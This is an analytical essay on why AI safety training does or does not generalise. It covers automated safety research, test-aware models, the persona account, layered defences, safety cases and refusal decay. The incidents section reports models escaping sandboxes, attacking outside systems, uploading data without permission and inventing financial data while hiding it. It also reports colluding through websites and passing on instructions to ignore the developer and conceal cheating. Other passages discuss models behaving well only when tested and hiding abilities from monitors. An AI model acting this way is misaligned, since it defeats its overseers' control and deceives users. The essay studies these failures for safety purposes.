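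Safety pretraining still works by example. It uses far more examples than fine-tuning, across more kinds of text, which should leave fewer gaps, but it provides no rule for predicting where the remaining 8.4% will occur.

### Ten failures and a held-out test

The broadest test of whether safety fixes carry over comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 design safety training for ten failures, one at a time, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and checked the score before trying again.

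Each agent saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions, and a monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model. Another benchmark was withheld from the agents entirely. For example, for hidden instructions, the agents worked on text-based tests, while the withheld benchmark used an assistant with tools. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark.

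Chen and colleagues then chose methods by their hidden-benchmark results and tested them with an auditing model. The auditing model invented situations and tried to make the trained models misbehave in conversations of one, three or five turns. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The methods also worked against deception in a model 4.5 times the size, and against other failures in models up to 4.7 times the size.

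These results are strong evidence against the idea that safety training never affects behaviour beyond its examples. But the improvement generalised only when the agents optimised for several benchmarks instead of one. This fits the critics' worry about samples fairly well, since training on one kind of sample taught the model something too narrow.

In the two runs that Chen and colleagues report as comparisons, the agents' usual procedure closed between 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score on flattery and a perfect score. The checks on general ability could miss a drop of around 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, though each fall was within the margin of error.

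Twenty-eight human researchers, each with at least a year in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures, supplied ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

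The agents produced 1,601 methods. The search was impressive, but agents that knew which method would work would not have needed to try so many. The result supports the view that safety can advance through measurement and repeated correction more than it supports the claim that anyone can predict which corrections will generalise.

In another experiment, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had chosen the data by repeatedly running that kind of audit, so the 65% may overstate the early version's performance. None of these experiments tested whether the improvements would survive extensive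 further training on other tasks.

### When a model can recognise the test

Choosing training methods by their test scores is also a problem because a model can score better either by behaving better or by learning to recognise tests and behave well in them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues that shows the second possibility. Hua's team trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added these annotations when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

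A scheming model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate, so it has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks someone is checking. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, faced this difficulty when they trained models against scheming in September 2025. If a model schemes less in tests after this training, the training may have changed its aims or only made it more careful while observed, and the test score alone can't show which.

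In their work on larger models and on Claude, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model noticeably more aware of being tested. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on the awareness being visible, and a model that recognised a test without mentioning it might pass.

### Whether "training selects a persona" is a theory

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic state the persona account most fully. In their view, a model learns characters in pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain the behaviour users see. They do not claim the idea is original, and others had proposed it by 2022.

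This account predicts that training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Suppose a developer trains a model to write scam emails that seem to come from a bank. Con artists write such emails and honest assistants mostly don't, so the model should also become less honest about other things. If each request explains that the bank's security trainer needs a sample for a staff course, writing the same emails is no longer a sign of bad character, so the training should not make the model less honest elsewhere.

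Researchers using a method called inoculation prompting changed the requests in the training data to ask explicitly for insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned. This result is the best evidence for the persona account, because the code was essentially the same and only what it implied about the writer had changed. Still, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which such prompts made 2 of 6 models more willing to misbehave when asked outright.

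Marks and colleagues say it would count against the account if a model behaved very unlike any human, fictional character or other persona in the training text. Another possible refutation is a model that turns malicious after training on examples that only a decent person would produce.

It is hard to tell which character a model will learn from its training examples, because the same example can fit many characters. Someone who writes insecure code might be malicious, sarcastic or careless, and these people behave differently in other situations. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad examples and then asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI.

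| Fine-tuned on | Harmful answers, worst of ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

A villain might admit to being one or lie about it, so the persona account is consistent with either result. Nobody could have used it to predict that training on bad medical advice would produce confessions and training on bad legal advice would produce denials. Betley's insecure-code GPT-4o, by contrast, rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100.

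In work from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well on chat-like prompts, but the model remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises this result and counts it as evidence that models learn personas. But a model with one stable persona should behave alike in both settings, unless that persona is a hypocrite. If the persona account can always add hypocrisy to explain such differences, it is hard to disprove. This is the same looseness that Kitcher's demand for stringent patterns of explanation is meant to rule out.

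Fine-tuning may do more than select a different character. Costa and Vicente asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme answers available 73% of the time, up from 19%. Secure code raised the figure to 48%, so about half of the increase came from fine-tuning of any kind. If insecure code had only replaced the Assistant with someone nastier, the model should still have played the other people as well as before. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

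The persona account does better on generalisation than on the other four requirements. It gives the direction of an effect and sometimes a way to prevent it, but not the effect's size, and it cannot explain why GPT-4o mini was unaffected. It also doesn't supply a target, since a developer still has to decide which character is safe, and for whom.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests found any misalignment. A developer could use this as an early warning, but only if the next failure involves a feature someone has already identified. Asking the model about itself is much less reliable, as the Qwen versions trained on legal and security advice show.

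The most recent training seems to count for more than earlier training, which the account does not predict. The account suggests that later examples add to the evidence about the Assistant's character, and if training simply added up evidence, its order should make no difference. Weckauff and colleagues trained on bad advice and on examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, in both orders. The claims of consciousness made the model less harmful when they came after the bad advice, but had almost no effect on harmfulness when they came before it.

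This evidence is least useful for judging how a model behaves under pressure. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything the model does, or whether the model has some agency of its own and only plays the part. They also want research into how the answer depends on a model's size and training. A developer who has trained a trustworthy Assistant would need that answer before relying on the Assistant's character in a much more capable model.

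## Whether separate safety measures add up

A developer who doubts any single safety measure can use several. To stop its model from helping with the fraudulent bank email, a company can train the model to refuse, filter its answers, restrict its tools and watch accounts for signs of fraud. The neighbour loses her savings only if all of these fail on the same request. This approach, called defence in depth, is probably the most practical answer to the complaint that AI safety has techniques but no theory. Each measure can be a point fix, as long as the measures don't all fail on the same requests.

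Dangerous industries have long relied on several layers of protection. A nuclear power station needs reliable equipment, surveillance that catches faults and a plan for emergencies. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast this approach with an older aim of alignment research, that of finding one extremely dependable technique. They prefer several layers because they doubt that any single technique could be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. But the layers help much less if they all fail for the same reasons.

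### Ten measures and one shared weakness

Suppose ten measures each fail on 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Dung and Mai use this example to show that ten mediocre measures can beat one good measure that fails 1% of the time. But if all ten always fail on the same requests, the joint failure rate stays at 10%.

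Real measures probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that 2% of dangerous requests are in a language that the safety data did not cover, and that these requests defeat every measure. For each measure to have the same overall failure rate of 10%, it must fail on about 8.2% of the other requests. If its failures on those requests are independent, the chance that k measures all fail is

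P(k) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816^k

| Number of measures | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% |

With the shared weakness, almost all the benefit comes from the first three measures. A developer who used ten and assumed they failed independently would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 200 million. Adding an eleventh measure that failed in the neglected language but was nearly perfect in every other would leave the rate at 2%, while adding one that failed half the time in every language would cut it to 1%. Dung and Mai therefore want researchers to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, often even over more reliable ones.

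A developer cannot tell which column of the table applies by testing each measure separately. If ten measures each fail 10% of the time, the share of cases in which all ten fail together could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. To narrow that range, the developer has to test the measures together or have a reason to think they fail under different conditions.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

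Dung and Mai looked for such grounds. They compared seven techniques for making highly capable systems safe against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. For each of the 49 pairs, they used published research to judge whether the condition could defeat the technique. They ran no experiments, and they left out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm a badly trained system can do.

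The techniques include RLHF and AI feedback. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor labels examples used to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty and change it, much as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona feature. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals.

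Most of the failure modes concern the systems themselves. A system might become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps, pretend to be aligned from early in its development, or collude with the systems that are supposed to check it. It might also become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, or generalise dangerously from its safety training. Another failure mode is that judging a piece of work may not be much easier than doing it. The last is what Dung and Mai call a "safety tax": a technique may make systems so expensive or so weak that developers don't use it.

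In the table, × means the failure mode can defeat the technique, – means it does not, and ? means it is unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
| AI feedback | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
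| Representation engineering | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | × | – | – | – | – | – | × |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their failure modes. All three start with a pretrained model and depend on judgements of its answers, so a problem with the model or the judgements affects all of them. RLHF differs only on collusion, because its feedback comes directly from people. Developers are also most likely to combine these three techniques, because they are cheap.

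The paper's text does not always agree with this table. It lists high capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark, and it warns that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. The closing discussion, however, says that representation engineering does not have problems with generalisation, although both the table and the detailed analysis list generalisation as a weakness.

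This last disagreement affects one of the paper's main recommendations, to combine debate with representation engineering. Dung and Mai say that the pair prevents almost all the failure modes. According to the table, the exception is dangerous generalisation, which can defeat six of the seven techniques. Like safety training, the pair would therefore leave open whether a model will generalise dangerously.

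The paper does not discuss pairing representation engineering with Scientist AI, but the two have no × in common in the table, so they appear to cover each other's weaknesses completely. But if Scientist AI costs too much, developers won't build it, and representation engineering will have no second layer to back it up. Cost is therefore a different kind of failure mode from the others, and counting crosses may overstate how useful expensive techniques are in combination.

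A shared × also does not mean that two techniques always fail together. Suppose a condition arises 2% of the time and gives each of three techniques an independent 50% chance of failing. All three then fail together 0.25% of the time, not 2%. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and the table is most useful as a list of overlaps to test. *Sleeper Agents* tested one of these overlaps and found that three kinds of safety training together still left the hidden behaviour in place. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues is slightly more encouraging, because models trained to refuse in different ways computed harm differently and so may have different gaps.

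Even if two techniques have different weaknesses, developers may not be able to combine them. Representation engineering and the three cheap techniques fit into the usual sequence of pretraining and further training. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a system gains its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new design. Private companies are unlikely to pay for the more expensive approaches while they fear falling behind, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects develop them. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if models began to resist being shut down, developers could use a training method that makes such resistance less likely.

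### Repairs that only hide a fault

Developers repeatedly repair their models and usually check each repair by rerunning the same tests. According to the alignment drift hypothesis, this can select for hidden faults if the tests are unreliable and never change, because each round of repairs removes the faults that the tests detect and leaves the ones they miss.

Suppose a test shows that a model will write scam emails, and its developers try one repair after another until the model passes. Of the possible repairs, 20% fix the fault, 5% teach the model to refuse only requests that resemble the test, and 75% have no effect. The developers discard the useless repairs but cannot tell the other two kinds apart, so one in five of the repairs they accept only hides the fault. If they repair ten separate faults this way, the model will pass all ten tests, but the chance that at least one fault is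 only hidden is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

The model in this example has become safer, since it has on average two hidden faults instead of ten open ones, but its developers can no longer find the faults that remain. Under a stronger version of the hypothesis, repeated repairs can make a model more dangerous. This requires a further assumption, such as that repairs create new faults or that a hidden fault does much more damage than an open one.

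A second test helps if it can detect faults that the usual one misses. If it caught 90% of the hidden faults, only about 2.4% of accepted repairs would be bad, and the chance that at least one of ten accepted repairs is bad would fall from 89% to about 22%. But developers who keep rejecting repairs until one passes both tests will eventually face the same problem with both. Chen and colleagues, for example, needed a fresh audit because they had used their withheld benchmark to choose between training methods.

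Alignment drift is still a conjecture as a general account of what happens to language models. Dung and Mai come closest to it when they discuss representation engineering. If developers train a model until its internal signs of deception disappear, it may learn to deceive more effectively instead of learning to stop. How often this happens depends on how easily training finds each solution. The 20% and 5% in the example are invented, and without a theory that supplies the real numbers, a developer cannot tell whether a long series of successful repairs is a good sign.

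### How much a clean test can show

The 3/n rule for clean tests comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests, which is (1 − p)^n for a system with failure rate p. Setting this chance to 5% gives the limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 10,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%, and with one failure it rises to about 0.047%. Confirming that the ten independent measures have a combined failure rate of one in ten billion would take about 30 billion trials without a failure, which is too many to run.

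Testing safety measures separately and multiplying the upper limits on their failure rates assumes that the measures fail independently. If a refusal and a filter each pass 10,000 trials, multiplying their limits gives a joint failure rate of at most about one in 11 million. If the two are tested together and pass 10,000 trials, the result supports a limit of only about one in 3,300. The independence assumption accounts for the entire 3,300-fold difference.

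The result also depends on what counts as a trial. An agent may take 1,000 actions to finish a long job. If each action has an independent 0.03% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. Ten thousand tested actions amount to only ten jobs of this length.

Even a small mismatch between the test and real use can matter more than the limit. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the tests left out, and the system fails on half of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, about 17 times the limit. Another million trials of the old kind would not reveal this. An attacker looks for such requests and can reuse one that works. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, all real use may be of a kind the tests left out.

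### What the 2026 incidents show about layers

In July 2026, OpenAI models in the company's internal cybersecurity tests got around limits on their internet access. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, they compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More cases came to light over the following months. The Romanian news report *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, from Mediafax, describes a long series of incidents over the summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped controlled test environments and sometimes hacked other organisations.

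Such an incident can involve two separate failures. Training fails if a model tries to do something its developers did not want, and containment fails if the model reaches something they meant to keep out of reach. Good containment can keep a badly trained model from harming outsiders, while a well-behaved model may never try to get out of a weak sandbox (the isolated environment in which developers run it).

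In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes accounts of two of OpenAI's later problems: an agent that contacted a public chatbot, and GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the company decided not to release. These and cases from the company's own disclosures show how differently the two kinds of failure can combine.

| What happened | Training | Containment |
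|---|---|---|
| Models attacked Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests | Did not keep the models within the limits of the test | Failed |
| A model put research data on the internet so that it could cite it | Did not stop the model from acting without permission | Failed, since the upload succeeded |
| A model left itself notes to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user | Did not make the model honest | Not at issue |
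| An agent queried a public chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions | Did not keep the agent within its limits | Failed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and went ahead without asking permission | Went backwards on both counts | Not at issue, and tests before release caught the problem |

The July attack is better evidence about containment than about finished models. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and developers cannot assume that a model will behave well during training and testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes this point and says that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and controls around the model once it is in use. The layer that failed in July was therefore one the company depended on heavily at that stage.

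GPT-6.1 Astra is a more awkward case for anyone who relies on successive improvements, because OpenAI's training produced a model that was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. The tests for deception worked, and so did the last layer, the decision to hold the model back. But a theory that met the composition requirement would have given the developers some warning of the problem before training.

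The incidents also suggest that the growing capability of models could weaken several layers at once. A more capable model is more likely to find a gap in its sandbox, and its reasoning may be harder to follow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax. Dung and Mai's table doesn't include monitoring or containment, but capability would probably be marked × for both.

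Collusion between models has also become less hypothetical. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that models used websites and software repositories to communicate and share information. In another case, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. This is a concern for developers who use one AI system to monitor another, although neither case shows a monitor helping the model it was supposed to watch.

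OpenAI published six reports of such behaviour on 16 September and said the reports do not show how often it happens. The public record is also incomplete. According to The Business Times, the company knew in the spring that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but did not disclose it, and it acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. OpenAI later said the wiki episode was not a security incident.

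Working out how well the layers combine requires data on failed escape attempts as well as successful ones. If models try to leave their sandbox 1,000 times and get out ten times, containment fails on 1% of the attempts that training did not prevent, but nobody can calculate that rate from the ten escapes alone. OpenAI's new disclosure framework covers attempts to evade oversight, whether or not they cause harm. Mowshowitz would like the company's rules for handling incidents to go further and count any attempt, including one that a model abandons for strategic reasons.

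Since July, OpenAI has strengthened several layers at once. In August, it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, during which it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. By November, it had decided that frontier models should have no live internet access during training. OpenAI says it also has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. This is a much better test than using last year's model, because containment has to withstand roughly the skill of the strongest models. But a model that had learned to hide its abilities might not try its hardest, so early deception could undermine both this test and the safety training.

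### Safety cases

The closest thing AI safety has to a joint framework for its techniques is the safety case, which combines the evidence about separate measures into one argument. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop and to deploy.

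OpenAI took up the idea on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that such a case will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

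The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and set a level of recognition at which further work is blocked. The programs that grade answers should not see a model's written reasoning. This rule addresses one route to alignment drift, in which a model learns only to reword its plans. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how a model is used later.

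Other rules concern the people who approve a training run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, someone has to look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. Mowshowitz would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the power to stop a run is not confined to one level of management. Executives who read the same document and face the same commercial pressure could easily make the same mistake.

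A written safety case lets reviewers check whether several safety measures could fail together. Suppose a developer argues that its model rarely tries to leave the sandbox, that the sandbox stops most attempts, and that monitors catch the rest before they do harm. A jump in capability might make all three claims false at once, and so might a model that behaves well only when it believes someone is watching. If the developer multiplied the three failure rates without considering such causes, the safety case would be bad, but a reviewer could find the mistake.

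The format does not provide the knowledge that goes into the argument. An aircraft manufacturer can draw on aerodynamics and long experience with materials. A developer of language models has to work out how far refusals generalise and whether its safety layers fail independently, and on these questions the safety case is only as good as the available theory. The safety case does better on the evidence requirement, because the developer has to commit to what would count against it. 卜 reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, a new problem that might invalidate a safety case must trigger the plan for pausing all affected training runs.

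Mowshowitz thinks that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. But he doubts that everything on the list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about "the enumeration pattern", presumably because working through a list of known risks gives little protection against unknown ones. This is a serious problem if the systems can find weaknesses their developers overlooked. It is a weaker objection to using safety cases for current models, since a developer with no list would miss the known risks as well as the unknown ones.

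Outsiders have begun to examine parts of OpenAI's argument. In November the company signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments will complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will check:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
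- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims do not support the conclusion independently of one another. If subversive reasoning is undetectable, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence that none occurred. Pachocki's remark about GPT-6 Astra therefore affects more than one claim on the list. The assessors also work under restrictions. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, but it can publish what employees tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

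Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross a set threshold of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that this becomes harder as capability grows. That is a sensible place to start, since the thresholds would then track a cause of failure that several layers of safeguards share. The company favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the basis for measuring capability. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI would combine it with other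 evaluations, which would have to catch a model that had become much better at getting around its safeguards but no better at predicting text.

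## Theories of why safety training holds or fails

A reviewer reading a safety case will want to know why a model's refusals should survive its next round of training. Developers can currently offer little beyond test results. Several research groups have tried to explain why refusals should last. Most study how training changes a model's weights, while one borrows from economics and treats the model as a rational agent with mistaken beliefs.

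### Why the first few tokens change most

Safety training changes the first few tokens of an answer far more than the rest. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, look for the cause in gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight. Training on an example answer minimises

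L = − Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

with one term for each token. Bach and colleagues argue that the early terms give stronger signals, for two reasons. Later tokens depend on longer chains of computation, which dilute the signal. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many terms at once.

Neither reason is conclusive for a transformer, the kind of network language models use. A transformer reads all earlier tokens through the same stack of layers, however far back they are, and uses the same weights at every position. The paper defines the size of the gradient at each position but reports other quantities instead.

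Bach and colleagues counted "base-favoured" tokens, which are vocabulary items that the model rates as more likely before safety training than after it. In harmful contexts, they found about 45 near the start of an answer and 35 later on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. They take these tokens as a sign of unfinished learning. But each model's probabilities add up to one, so if training changes them at all, some tokens must have been more likely before it. Even a model with perfect safety training would therefore have base-favoured tokens. The count also falls later in the answer, although the theory implies that learning is least complete there.

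A simpler explanation is that in SFT, the signal at each token depends on how wrong the model's prediction was. Suppose a base model is asked for a scam bank email and gives "Sorry" a 2% chance of being the first word of its reply, but gives each later word of the refusal a 95% chance once "Sorry" is in place. The first word then has an error of 0.98 and each later word has an error of 0.05, so training has little left to correct after the opening. This would also explain why Qi, Panda and colleagues needed only 256 examples to teach a model to break off partway through a harmful answer. The model gives a refusal in the middle of a scam email a low probability, so the refusal produces a strong signal even though it comes late.

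Bach and colleagues found a useful repair, which is to penalise tokens favoured by the base model. Applying this penalty while Llama-3.1-8B wrote its answers reduced the success rate of an attack that supplies the first four tokens of a harmful answer from 47.5% to 0.2%. They then built the penalty into training and tested it against longer openings. The attack's success rate fell from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The penalty amplifies whatever difference safety training has already made, so it should help no matter why that difference was small. Its success is therefore weak evidence for the explanation based on gradients.

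### How harmless training can bend towards harm

Harmless training often damages refusals, even though refusals seem to depend on only a small number of directions among a model's billions of weights. If 1,000 directions out of a billion matter, a random change to the weights puts on average only a millionth of its squared length into them, so training on maths problems, for example, should miss them almost entirely. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage to curvature, which describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move.

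A model with only two weights, m and s, shows the idea. Both start at zero. Raising m makes the model better at maths, and its refusals depend only on s, so that moving s away from zero does damage

D = ½ · h · s²

where h measures how steeply the damage rises. Suppose that the loss on the maths problems is

L(m, s) = −m − c · m · s

At the start, this loss slopes along m but is level along s, so training seems to leave the refusals alone. But once m has grown, raising s also improves the maths, and training begins to push on it. After a short time t, m is about t and s is about ct²/2, which gives

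D ≈ h · c² · t⁴ / 8

With h = 8 and c = 0.1, the damage is 0.01 at t = 1, 0.16 at t = 2 and 0.81 at t = 3. A developer who checked the slope only before training would have seen nothing wrong.

Springer and colleagues generalise this with three conditions, together called the Alignment Instability Condition. The conditions are that a few steep directions account for nearly all the possible damage, that the new task barely pushes along them at first, and that the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards them. They conclude that when all three hold, early damage grows at least as fast as t⁴. They measure damage as the drop in the log-probability of ideal answers and, for simplicity, assume that the model starts out matching those answers exactly.

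They call the damage "structurally inevitable", but this depends on the third condition. In the example, a task with c = 0 does no damage. For a real network, the fourth-power law also requires an argument that the error in the damage theorem stays small, because the theorem allows it to grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training. The example avoids this problem because its damage is exactly quadratic.

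The theory also leaves defenders some hope. Some existing defences compute the sensitive directions once and then block changes along them. In the two-weight model, blocking s throughout training would prevent all the damage. A block computed only once fails if the sensitive directions turn as the model changes, but Springer and colleagues accept that continually updating it could deal with this.

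Their experiments used two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and seven sets of training data. Another model graded the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmless school maths problems raised Llama's score only from 1.11 to 1.38, but Qwen's from 1.24 to 3.42. The researchers then calculated an "overlap score", which measures how far fine-tuning had moved each model along its sensitive directions. This score was higher after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful answers than after training on most of the harmless data.

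The main exception to the theory is a dataset of 100 ordinary instructions that an earlier method had picked out as likely to damage safety. Training on these instructions raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but their overlap score did not clearly distinguish them from the harmless data. This case most needed explaining because, unlike bad medical advice, the instructions are not visibly bad. The score also did not clearly track harmfulness in training with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights.

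Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but its formula uses the changes in the weights, so a developer has to fine-tune the model before calculating it. The score also does not show what caused those changes. Testing the cause would require measuring the curvature that links the new task to the sensitive directions, which they say still takes too much computation. Their main experiments do not test the fourth-power law.

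### Why old behaviour returns

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from a model's answers and work back to its weights. They define an alignment score S, the probability that the model gives an answer a judge would count as aligned. They then define two posterior distributions over the model's possible answers. A is the distribution given that the judge would count the answer as aligned, and B is the distribution given that the judge would not.

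"Posterior narrowness" describes how concentrated such a distribution is. If answers are one token long and training on one token has no side effects on others, the narrowness of A is the sum of its squared probabilities, ΣA². A model that always refuses with the same word has a narrowness of 1, while one that divides its refusals equally among four words has a narrowness of 4 × (¼)², or 0.25. One small step of SFT towards target answers p then changes S in proportion to

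S(1 − S) · [ (1 − S)·ΣB² − S·ΣA² + Σ(A − B)·p ]

Huang and colleagues call the first two terms in the square brackets the rebound force and the last one the driving force. Suppose a model refuses the bank request 90% of the time and divides its harmful answers equally among four openings. If it has only one way of refusing, the rebound force is 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.875. With four equally likely refusals, it is −0.2, less than a quarter as strong. Data unrelated to safety should provide little driving force in either direction, so the rebound force can gradually make the model refuse less often.

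This happens because SFT raises the probability of the target answer and lowers that of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. If the model has a single stock refusal, the whole reduction falls on that refusal. The formula for the best RLHF model does not predict this loss.

The simplified formula contains no memory of the model's earlier state, although the word "rebound" suggests one. If good and bad answers are equally varied, the formula predicts that S will move towards 50%, whatever the model did before. The full theory adds a kernel, which describes how training on one token in one context changes the model's predictions in other contexts. Huang and colleagues assume that the relative pattern of these effects stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. The kernel describes the kind of connection between prompts that the mathematics of RLHF leaves out, but nobody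 can yet measure the whole kernel in a large model.

The experiments therefore tested the direction of the predicted effects. Huang and colleagues first trained models to behave safely and then trained them on unsafe answers. They also trained models on data that cause emergent misalignment and then on harmless data. In both cases the models quickly returned to roughly their original behaviour, however long the first stage lasted.

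To test narrowness, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles, and compared models at the same level of safety. Those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, whether the next stage used unsafe answers or Alpaca's ordinary instructions.

One prediction is that a model relearns an old behaviour faster than it first learned it. Huang and colleagues trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until the score was close to where it began, and then trained the behaviour in again. The longer the first stage was, the faster the models relearned. This held for safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of film reviews. So a model that seems to have recovered from emergent misalignment may become misaligned again after only a few training steps, and a test of its behaviour would not reveal this risk.

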